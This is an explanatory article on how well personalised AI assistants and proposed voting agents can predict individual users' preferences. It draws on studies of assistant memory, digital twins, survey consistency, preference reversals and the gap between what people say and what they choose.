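# How accurately personalised AI assistants model individual users' preferences

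## What an assistant has to get right about its user

A personalised AI assistant is a program that adapts its answers, recommendations or actions to one person. Most current assistants combine a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text, with stored information about the user. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping all work this way in 2026. Companies and researchers now also want these systems to answer surveys in a person's place, to shop, and in some proposals to vote. All of these uses depend on how accurately a system can predict what that person wants.

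Suppose a user, Nora, has talked to the same assistant for two years and buys most of her household goods through it. Her chats include a complaint to her landlord about damp, a comparison of mortgage rates and a remark that her city ought to build more homes. Her purchases include a child's bicycle, a compost bin and a ticket to a fundraising dinner for a neighbourhood association. In November her city votes on a measure that would allow buildings of up to four homes on plots where the law now permits only one. Nora asks the assistant how she would vote on the measure, which she has never discussed with it.

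Voting is a good test because the answer is definite. A reply can be slightly too formal and still be useful, but a ballot offers only yes or no, and the assistant casts it in Nora's name. In a close election, a small error rate across many users could change the result.

### User models, personas and digital twins

A *user model* is whatever an assistant stores or infers about one person and uses to predict or serve their preferences. It can have several parts. Nora's might consist of a list of notes, a running summary of her chats and a search tool for her past orders.

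Evidence of a person's preferences comes in two kinds. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants in a survey, an interview or written instructions, such as Nora's remark about building more homes. A *revealed preference* is what her choices imply she wants. Nora's dinner ticket may be one, since the association opposes the measure, but she may have gone to meet her neighbours. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two as ways of instructing an agent, starting from the observation that people often cannot put their preferences fully into words.

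To use such evidence, researchers usually turn it into text. A *persona* is a description of a person that goes into a model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. It can be as short as an age and a postcode. A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed data about one real person and told to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters on personality, reasoning, economic choices and demographics. Participants had spent an average of 145 minutes on the questions. Nora has never answered a questionnaire like that. Her assistant has the records of two years of errands, which may contain more about her daily life and less about her opinions.

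A *voting agent* is an AI agent that recommends or casts a vote for one particular user. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* gives the example of the California ballot, where voters face dozens of state and local initiatives and might welcome an agent that had learned their values. Some working systems already come close. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform for public deliberation on which each user's agent keeps a persistent memory, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements under discussion. Users need not attend, or even know about, most of the deliberations their agents join.

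### Where assistants get their information

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists five possible sources of information about a user: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. The user writes custom instructions herself, and the rest accumulates as she uses the product. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its newest memory system, ChatGPT at first wrote short notes during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as "remember". Since April 2025, a background process has also built a picture of the user from past chats. The 2026 version relies much more on that process and can revise entries as time passes, for example by changing an upcoming trip to a past one.

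Other companies draw on different records. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation and, on paid plans, can also search old chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had launched Personal Intelligence, a Gemini feature. If users connect the relevant accounts, it can use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube history, along with data from Search, Maps and Shopping. Amazon combines a customer's shopping activity with details the customer has mentioned, such as her children's ages or a preference for organic produce.

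ChatGPT saves most memories about its users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European data-protection law and donated it. The researchers looked for requests containing phrases such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found none for 96% of the memories. They would have missed requests worded differently, but such misses are unlikely to explain most of the 96%. Of all the memories, 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

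The same study found that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. That reduces the worry that the assistant makes things up, but it is much less informative about how well the entries predict a user's preferences. An assistant could not infer Nora's view of zoning from an accurate note that she complained about damp. The entries came from ChatGPT's itemised notes, so the percentages may not hold for the newer background summaries.

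What the memory store omits also matters for a housing vote. By default, Claude saves nothing about politics, religious beliefs, health and similar subjects. Users can switch these topics on, but Claude then saves only what comes up afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If Nora's assistant were Claude on its default settings, its memory could include her landlord and her mortgage plans but none of her political views. It might still find her remark about building more homes by searching the old chat.

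Users can inspect some of these stores more fully than others. Anthropic says Claude's settings list everything it remembers, by topic. ChatGPT provides a summary that may omit details, and OpenAI warns that the sources listed under a personalised reply may not include everything that influenced the reply. A ChatGPT user who wants to know why the assistant predicts she will vote yes may get only part of the answer.

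### The average, the differences and the person

A claim that a model predicts people's answers well can refer to three different targets. One is the average answer of people in general to a question, the *item mean*. Another is the differences between people: who stands above or below the average, and by how much. The third is this person's answer to this question. A simple sum connects them:

Nora's answer = item mean + Nora's deviation

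The *deviation* is the difference between one person's answer and the item mean. Suppose a survey measures support for the housing measure from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes yes. The city's average is 62. Nora stands at 35 and will vote no, while her neighbour Paul stands at 80. Three imaginary systems predict their answers:

| | City average | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 62 | 35 | 80 |
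| System A | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| System B | 62 | 58 | 66 |
| System C | 62 | 38 | 77 |

System A gets the average exactly right, which is enough for a pollster who needs only that. But it has no information about Nora and wrongly predicts that she will vote yes. System B correctly estimates that she is less keen than Paul, but it gives her a deviation of −4 when the true one is −27, so it also predicts a yes. Only System C would fill in her ballot correctly. Yet A and B are both right about Paul, and in a city where most people vote yes they will be right about most voters. Their overall accuracy can look respectable even though they mispredict the votes of people who differ from the majority.

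Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies in which people and their digital twins, AI models given data about them, answered the same questions. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's real answer, relative to the range of the answer scale, with 1 as a perfect score. Twins with the full personal record scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. So the model achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers without any personal data. When given 14 demographic facts about the person, it scored 0.746, which was statistically indistinguishable from its score with the full record.

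The full record of 500 answers did help a little with the differences between people. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across participants between the twins' answers and the real ones, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.20 with the full record, 0.145 with demographics alone and 0.08 with no personal information. An assistant no more accurate than this would treat Nora mostly as it would treat any tenant of her age, income and party.

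Errors fall unevenly across users. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 missed by 0.50 points on average, but by about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most people in the sample scored high on openness (the median was 4.25), so a model could do well on average by rating nearly everyone as open. Gemma, a much smaller model, had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. GPT-4 and the three small open models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Splitting the error this way is useful for any model, because if Nora is unusual, the average over all users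 is a poor guide to the error she will meet.

### Adapting a reply, recommending and acting

How much an assistant has to get right about its user depends on what it does with its predictions. Adapting the style of a reply requires the least. A few explicit instructions can tell the assistant much of what it needs to know, and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, because a user who prefers short answers and gets a long one notices at once and can say so.

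An assistant has to get more right about its user to make recommendations. In an example from OpenAI, a user is planning a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT suggests wildlife parks and quiet dinners because earlier chats showed a taste for both. Amazon adds a short explanation of why a customer might like a product to some of its pages. The user still decides, which catches many errors but not all, because she cannot choose a better option she never saw. A recommender should at least do better than a generic list, so it has to capture some of the differences between people.

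When an assistant acts without asking, the user has no chance to correct a wrong prediction before it takes effect. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may choose an itinerary with a very long layover, which the traveller would have refused but did not think to rule out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that one feature of Amazon's assistant puts items into a cart for the customer to review before checkout, while another buys a product automatically once it reaches a target price.

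Automatic buying leaves the system almost nothing to infer, though, because the customer has already named the product and the price. A voting agent that answers for Nora on a measure she has never mentioned would have to infer her answer entirely, and then act on it. She could not take back a wrong vote as she could return a wrong parcel, and unless the agent reported to her, she might never learn how it had voted. Before an agent votes for her, it needs to be proven on the third target, her own answer to this question, and it needs some way to recognise when it does not have that answer.

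The memory tests that companies describe are weak evidence that an assistant can infer opinions a user has never expressed. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows known preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and it reports gains on all three. In its examples, the user has already provided the relevant information. A user who has said they are vegetarian, for instance, should get vegetarian meals when they ask for meal ideas. Success of this kind does support better replies and recommendations.

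### The order of the work

Any case for a voting agent has to start with how consistently Nora answers. If she answers the same question differently a month later, no model can match her reliably, so a model should be judged against her own consistency. Someone then has to build a user model from evidence of what she wants, taken from her statements, her choices or both. That model has to be scored on *held-out questions*, whose answers it never received, because it could look up any answer it had already seen.

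A good score on a questionnaire doesn't show whether the assistant will apply the same preference when Nora mentions the subject in passing, or when an agent fills in a form for her, so those settings should be tested next. Nora, or whoever sets the rules for such agents, can then decide what to delegate. Part of that decision is whether the agent should vote as Nora would (the delegate standard) or for what serves her interests (the trustee standard), which an accuracy score can't settle.

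## How consistent people's own choices are

Nora might tell a pollster in September that she will vote for a housing measure, then say in October that she will vote against it. A model might correctly predict that she wavers but not which answer she will give on a particular day. The usual measure of how well people agree with themselves is *test-retest consistency*, or how closely they repeat their answers when asked the same questions again.

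### The same questions a few weeks later

Peng and colleagues gave their digital twins personal records from a survey called Twin-2K-500, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. The survey ran in early 2025, and 2,058 Americans completed all four waves. The first three waves included 16 decision-making experiments, most of them classics, and a shopping exercise in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The last wave repeated the experiments and the shopping exercise, 88 questions in all, roughly two to four weeks after people first answered them.

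The researchers scored each second answer against the first using the method Peng and colleagues used to score their twins' predictions. Someone who moved from 35 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100 would score 0.90. A yes-or-no question scores 1 if the answer stayed the same and 0 if it changed. The average score over all the tasks was 0.817.

Random guessing scored 0.592 on the same questions, because a random answer on a scale is usually close enough to the right one to earn partial credit. People's second answers scored only about 55% of the way from random guessing to perfect repetition. Using the same survey, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, estimate that 61% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer is stable and 39% is noise.

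Test-retest consistency is a useful benchmark for a model, but a model's accuracy can exceed it. If Nora says yes to a question nine times in ten, each time independently, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), yet a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A retest compares one noisy answer with another, whereas a good model predicts the preference behind both. In this example, a model could exceed 90% only if it had information about what leads her to say no on some occasions.

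Averages changed far less than individual answers did. In the first wave, 45.4% of respondents supported more deportations of people living in the country illegally, compared with 45.1% in the last wave. The share who refused a hypothetical vaccine went from 45.1% to 44.8%. Individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. If 8,000 of a city's 100,000 voters moved from yes to no and another 8,000 moved from no to yes, a poll would show no change, but voting agents that relied on the earlier answers would get 16,000 votes wrong.

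### When the question changes the answer

Some changes follow a pattern, such as the *framing effect*, in which two descriptions of the same outcomes lead people to different choices. For example, if a treatment would save 200 of 600 patients, people tend to be more willing to gamble on an alternative when they are told that 400 will die than when they are told that 200 will be saved. In both rounds of Toubia and colleagues' survey, respondents who read about losses leaned further towards the risky option than those who read about gains.

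Each respondent saw one description, and saw the same one again in the last wave, so the score of 0.817 measures consistency when the wording stays the same. In Nora's chats with her assistant, the wording varies. She might mention housing once while complaining about her rent and once while complaining about parking, and her views may well look less steady across those two chats than in a repeated survey.

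A puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows another pattern. In a standard version, a person chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

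The standard theory of rational choice, which assumes that people maximise expected utility, rules out this combination. Write *u* for how much she values each prize. Taking the certain million implies that

0.11 *u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.01 *u*($0)

once the 89% chance of $1 million, which both options share, drops out. Her second choice implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No way of valuing the three prizes fits both choices. In Twin-2K-500, where each respondent faced only one form of the problem, the two groups chose differently in both rounds.

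Someone could give the same answers to Allais's two choice problems every time and so score perfectly on a retest. A model with enough examples of her choices could predict them, so long as it didn't assume that she weighs every gamble by the same rule. She would be easier to predict than a user whose choices vary at random.

*Preference reversals* are the most awkward pattern for anyone building a user model, because they depend on how the person states her preference. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

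| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, win 12 chips | 1/12, lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, win 79 chips | 10/12, lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

When gamblers had to choose between a safer bet and a long shot, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

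Slovic's explanation is that pricing a bet draws people's attention to the amounts of money at stake. They start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the probabilities. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% in later experiments that replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

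These inconsistencies can cost people money. Suppose a gambler prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but values the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. If she will trade on those terms, a dealer can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for 8. She ends up with no bet and 4 fewer chips, and the dealer can start again. Slovic reports that researchers turned some participants into "money pumps" in this way.

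People's preferences also reverse on questions of public policy. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants filled in a missing figure, such as one programme's cost, to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Voting is also a choice between options, so an assistant that learned Nora's views by asking how much she would pay for public services could mispredict her vote even if she answered sincerely.

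### Constructed preferences and noisy questions

Researchers disagree about what these patterns imply about the mind. Slovic's view is that people often have no ready-made preference to report. When a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, they construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and different questions bring different things to mind. If he is right, Nora may have no view on zoning for an assistant to discover until somebody asks her.

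Reversals are hard to remove, which is part of the case for this view. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They paid participants according to their choices, allowed them to say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, in case people behaved differently around psychologists. The reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated them, but in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Nora, by contrast, will vote on the housing measure once, with no feedback on whether her vote reflected what she wanted.

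The main reply is that much of the instability in people's answers comes from measurement error. People may hold steady views but give different answers because questions are vague and response scales are awkward. Someone whose support for a policy stays at 58 out of 100 might tick "somewhat agree" one month and "neither agree nor disagree" the next.

Averaging several answers helps to separate the two explanations. Random errors in different directions tend to cancel, so a score based on many questions should be much steadier than any single answer. If one question has a retest correlation of 0.4, and ten equally good questions measure the same attitude with independent errors, the standard formula puts the retest correlation of their average at 0.87:

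(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87

Averaging doesn't remove a systematic effect of framing or response method. Ten questions that all mention parking will push Nora's answers in the same direction, so their average will be steady but biased. Random error and systematic effects can both influence the same person's answers, but the casino results are too lopsided for random error alone to explain.

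### Political opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse started the debate about voters in 1964, when he argued that many people have no real opinion on issues that politicians treat as important, and that some respondents in effect answer at random when a survey requires an answer. Such answers became known as *non-attitudes*. An assistant that saved one as a fact about its user would be storing a random answer.

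The best-known version of the measurement-error reply is *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008), which averaged multiple survey questions and found stable policy opinions throughout the public. But as Freeder and colleagues (2018) point out, this shows stability at least in broad "issue domains", a weaker claim than stability on each policy. The distinction matters for voting agents because each ballot measure is a single policy with its own details. An average over ten questions might show beyond doubt that Nora favours more housing in general, but she may still dislike the part of a measure that allows four homes on a plot.

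How much of the variation in answers to a specific policy question is stable? Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, estimated this from a survey that put the same policy questions to Americans in January and late February 2014. Of the 1,137 people in the first round, 513 also took part in the second. The model behind the estimate treats a person's underlying answer as a sum:

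answer = effect of general ideology + stable view on this issue + change between occasions

On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation between answers, stable views on the particular issue for 42% and instability for 45% (figures are rounded). Over half of the variation was stable, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Converse. But people's positions on a single left-right scale did not predict most of that stable part. An assistant that inferred Nora's votes from her general politics would miss most of what is stable in her views.

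Stability varied widely between issues and between people. Views on immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care were among the steadiest, and views on trade unions were the least steady. Instability made up 38% of the variation among people who knew more about politics and 51% among people who knew less. Lauderdale and colleagues expected even more instability on lower-profile issues, which would include a city zoning rule.

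A yes-or-no vote may be somewhat easier to predict than these figures suggest, because people were more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. Most of the survey questions offered several positions on each side of the status quo. When the researchers merged those positions so that only the direction of change counted, the share they attributed to ideology rose from 14% to 20%, and the share they attributed to instability fell by the same amount.

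Two rounds of a survey can't distinguish noise from a real change of mind, and some answers that look like noise have a reason. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (*Political Analysis*) studies people whose preference on one issue depends on what happens on another. Nora might support larger buildings only if the city also pays for a new bus line. She may say yes to the housing measure if she reads about the bus line first, and no if she reads about it afterwards. Two survey experiments confirmed that such preferences explain why answers change with the order of the questions. An assistant could learn Nora's condition, but only if it stored more than a yes or a no.

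### Moral choices

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how consistent people are about matters of life and death by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many years of life each stood to gain, how long each had waited and how many children depended on them. The experiment followed a smaller one, in which Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions to fewer than 50 participants over ten sessions in two weeks.

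Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons between two patients, and six of these appeared twice, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. They also changed their answers more often when the comparison was close by their own standards, as estimated from their other choices.

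The study began with 1,410 people, but the analysis left out anyone who failed an attention check or completed fewer than three sessions. Those who remained were probably more careful than average, so other people may change their answers more often.

The experiment also showed that models predicted choices less accurately for people who were less consistent. For each participant, the researchers trained small neural networks on some of that person's choices and tested them on others. They grouped participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much their apparent decision rule shifted between sessions. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Errors for the unstable group also tended to increase as more questions came between training and testing. These networks are much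 simpler than a current assistant, but a more capable model would still have to predict the same changing answers.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a model should give more weight to their earlier, more careful answers. But they may instead have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers a better guide. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system would also need information about people's reasons.

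### Testing whether choices fit together

Repeating a question is one way to test whether a person's choices are consistent. Economists can also test this without repeating questions, by checking whether the person's different choices could all come from the same tastes.

Suppose Nora has $10 a month to spend on coffee and tea. In the first month coffee costs $2 a bag and tea costs $1, and she buys four bags of coffee and two of tea. In the second month the prices swap, and so do her quantities. The cost of each basket is as follows:

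| | 4 coffee, 2 tea | 2 coffee, 4 tea |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1: coffee $2, tea $1 | $10 (her purchase) | $8 |
| Month 2: coffee $1, tea $2 | $8 | $10 (her purchase) |

In the first month she could have bought the tea-heavy basket and had $2 left for more coffee or tea. She bought the coffee-heavy basket, so economists say it is *revealed preferred* to the tea-heavy one. In the second month she bought the tea-heavy basket when she could have bought the coffee-heavy one. If she always prefers more coffee or tea to less, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

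The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends this check to any number of purchases. If she buys one basket when another costs no more, the first is directly revealed preferred to the second. These comparisons can form chains, so if her choices rank A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. The axiom then requires that she never buy C when A is strictly cheaper. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some stable ranking of baskets, in which more is always better, could explain them all.

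Few people are perfectly consistent over many purchases, so it helps to measure how inconsistent they are. Afriat's *efficiency index* does this by shrinking every budget by the same factor, *e*, until the contradictions disappear. An alternative then counts against a purchase only if it fits within the smaller budget. With *e* at 0.9, Nora's budget for the comparison is $9. The rejected baskets cost $8, which is still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the budget is $8, neither basket is strictly cheaper, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8. Roughly, this means her purchases fit a single set of tastes if she is allowed to waste up to a fifth of her money.

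This test and a retest can give opposite results. If prices kept swapping and Nora kept buying the same two baskets, her choices would be perfectly repeatable but would fail the coherence test every time. If both goods instead cost $1 and she bought six bags of coffee and four of tea one month, then four of coffee and six of tea the next, she would have changed her answer to the same question. That change does not violate the axiom, because the baskets cost the same and she may like them equally.

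A low index doesn't prove that she chose badly. In the example, she always buys more of whichever drink is more expensive, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of quality. An assistant that treated her purchases as mistakes would correct a habit she might defend. A high index is also weak evidence of consistency if she rarely faced prices that could have exposed a contradiction.

The same logic applies to votes, which involve rankings rather than prices. If Nora says she prefers the four-home rule to the current law, the current law to a two-home compromise, and the compromise to the four-home rule, any ranking of all three that an agent makes for her will contradict at least one of those preferences.

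### What to do with an unstable preference

The simplest way to deal with inconsistent answers is to ask more than once. This works well for a user with a clear preference but badly for one who is nearly split. If a user would say yes nine times in ten, a single answer matches their preference 90% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers matches it 97% of the time. If they would say yes only six times in ten, asking three times raises the figure from 60% to 65%. The questions should come on different days and in different words, since three identical questions in a row would mostly test whether the user remembers their last answer.

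Whatever she answers, the assistant should record the uncertainty along with the answer. A memory entry that reads "supports the housing measure" leaves out most of the information from the repeated questions. If the entry also included the dates, the wording, and her two yeses and one no, the assistant could later notice if her noes had all come after she read the full text of the measure. That pattern would look more like a change of mind than noise.

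When people form their preferences as they choose, Slovic suggests helping them do so deliberately, by setting out the considerations and weighing them one at a time. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that a doctor who explains the options to a patient is helping to create the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating. An assistant that explains a ballot measure is in much the same position, and may be explaining it to thousands of other voters too.

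When a user's answer depends on how a choice is described, the assistant should let the user decide. Suppose Nora says yes to a ballot measure described as "more homes for local families" and no to the same measure described as "bigger buildings on your street". If the assistant broke the tie with a third description, its wording could decide her vote. It should show her both descriptions and let her fill in the ballot herself.

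## Asking users what they want or watching what they choose

An assistant can learn what users want by asking them or by studying what they have already chosen. Repeating either method would show how consistent its results are, but wouldn't fill in what it misses. When asked, users mention only the preferences they think of and are willing to share. Their past choices are limited to the options they had, and they made some of those choices out of habit or for someone else.

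### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang collected both kinds of evidence from the same people. Between February and April 2026, they asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

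For each participant, the researchers set up two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices and the other the written instructions. The researchers scored each agent by its *match rate*, the share of the person's actual choices it predicted correctly. They excluded six people whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted text into them, which left 267 participants.

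| Basis for the prediction | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude with instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with the 13 choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

A coin toss would score 50%, so Claude did fairly well without knowing anything about the person. The written instructions added six percentage points and the choices added nine. The economic model assumed that each person maximises expected utility with a fixed attitude to risk and makes some random errors. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, so Claude had no advantage in interpreting the choices.

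The instructions Claude wrote from the choices predicted about as well as the choices themselves. Words can therefore express the necessary information, but people found it hard to write down. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. They used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, which used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. An instruction to take the highest prize unless the chance is too low leaves the agent to guess what counts as too low.

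Seeing just two of a person's choices could help Claude as much as the written instructions did, if the choices were between lotteries of similar value or came from problems like Allais's. Two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, brought the match rate to only 68%. Nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way, so Claude can learn little from them about how one person differs from another.

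Results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People who showed more Allais-type patterns were harder to predict from either source. Each additional pattern went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. These people may have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility needs to describe only how she values different amounts of money, while others may also need to describe how they treat small probabilities.

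Participants were poor judges of which agent served them better. When asked to pick between two agents that differed in accuracy, only 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was mainly that their expectations were wrong.

This test was a little harsh on them, though, because it used only 13 choices. A single lucky prediction moves an agent's match rate by almost eight points, more than twice the average gap between the agents, so some people who picked the "worse" agent may have picked the one that would serve them better in the long run. For the same reason, an assistant that tried both methods on a user's past choices would need many choices to tell which method suited the user better.

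The experiment also favoured choices in one respect, because it used 13 lottery choices to predict 13 similar ones. Nora's grocery orders are not so closely related to her preferences on zoning. Since none of the new pairs exactly repeated an old one, the experiment also can't show how much of the remaining error came from people choosing inconsistently.

Past choices also did better in a less artificial setting. *DRACULA* (2026) tested agents that carry out research for a user, using GPT-4.1 to propose actions the agent might take. Users selected 74% of the actions GPT-4.1 generated from their descriptions of ideal behaviour, and 86% of those it generated from their past selections. But suggestions based on past selections did only modestly better than generic ones, which means that much of what users liked was not personal to them.

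### What choices leave out

In the lottery experiment, people chose for themselves from options that the researchers had set. Everyday choices are harder to interpret because it is often unclear what the other options were or who the choice was for. Nora may have rented a damp flat because it was the only one she could afford, in which case her lease is no evidence that she tolerates damp. She may have bought the child's bicycle for a nephew. If the assistant wrongly inferred that she was a parent, it might then use that mistake to predict her views on schools and traffic.

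An assistant can also restrict the options itself. If it shows Nora three detergents and she buys the one at the top, it may record a preference that its own ranking produced. Search engines have the same problem, because people tend to click results near the top even when better ones are further down. Eye-tracking studies helped engineers correct for this, as Kleinberg et al. (2023) recount in *The Inversion Problem*. People also tend to explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy something new.

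Impulse causes a different kind of error. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest actually hopes someone will take it away.

Their mathematical model applies this idea to an online feed. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a reflective side, which wants to watch for a while and then stop. Each video appeals to her impulsive side with probability *p*, and she then moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each video, her reflective side has had enough with probability 1 − *q*. If what appeals to one side is independent of what the other side wants, the average session is

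videos watched = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first term is the number of videos she wants to watch, and the second is the number she watches on impulse after that. Suppose a wanted video is worth 1.5 to her reflective side, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and each video costs 1 in time she could have spent elsewhere. Three imaginary feeds then compare as follows:

| | Wanted videos | Extra videos | Session length | Net value to her |
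|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile feed (*q* ≈ 0.93, *p* = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting feed (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

A company that records only session length would see the same improvement in both new feeds, though one makes her better off and the other worse off. If the company made the tempting feed even more tempting and *p* reached 0.9, she would watch nine extra videos and the net value would fall to −4. She would then quit, because her reflective side decides whether to open the app. This could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

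An audit of Facebook suggests something similar happens in practice. Kleinberg et al. report that in the United States, Facebook's feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for White users, and vice versa. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The differences remained after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content, and surveyed users valued both groups' posts about equally.

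Some of those users may have hidden a preference they were ashamed of, but two other findings don't depend on what users said. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure appeared to increase the bias. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that the feed had learned from automatic clicks.

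More behavioural data would not solve this, since it would mainly help the system to predict the same clicks. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers need to draw on psychology instead. One approach is to compare actions that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. Another is to ask a small sample of users what they were glad to have seen, and use their answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. This second approach works for groups, but it could misjudge an individual who is happy with choices that others regret.

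All of this work treats people's reflective preferences as the ones that count. That assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets her evening on a video app, but less obviously right for someone who thoroughly enjoys cartoons while saying she ought to watch documentaries.

### What statements leave out

People omit things from their instructions because they can't foresee every case. A traveller might forget to rule out a long layover, for example. People may also not know which qualities in an answer they respond to. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI answers with how they rated 29,347 answers. Participants first scored the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Up to four AI models then answered each participant's opening request, and the participant rated every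 answer.

Of the features the researchers measured, an answer's length was most strongly associated with its rating, though the survey had never asked about length. Among answers to the same request, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 100. Answers with lists and headings also tended to get higher ratings, and refusals lower ones. A questionnaire about accuracy and safety would therefore have missed much of what these people favoured. The answers date from late 2023, however, and people may react differently to the longer answers of current models.

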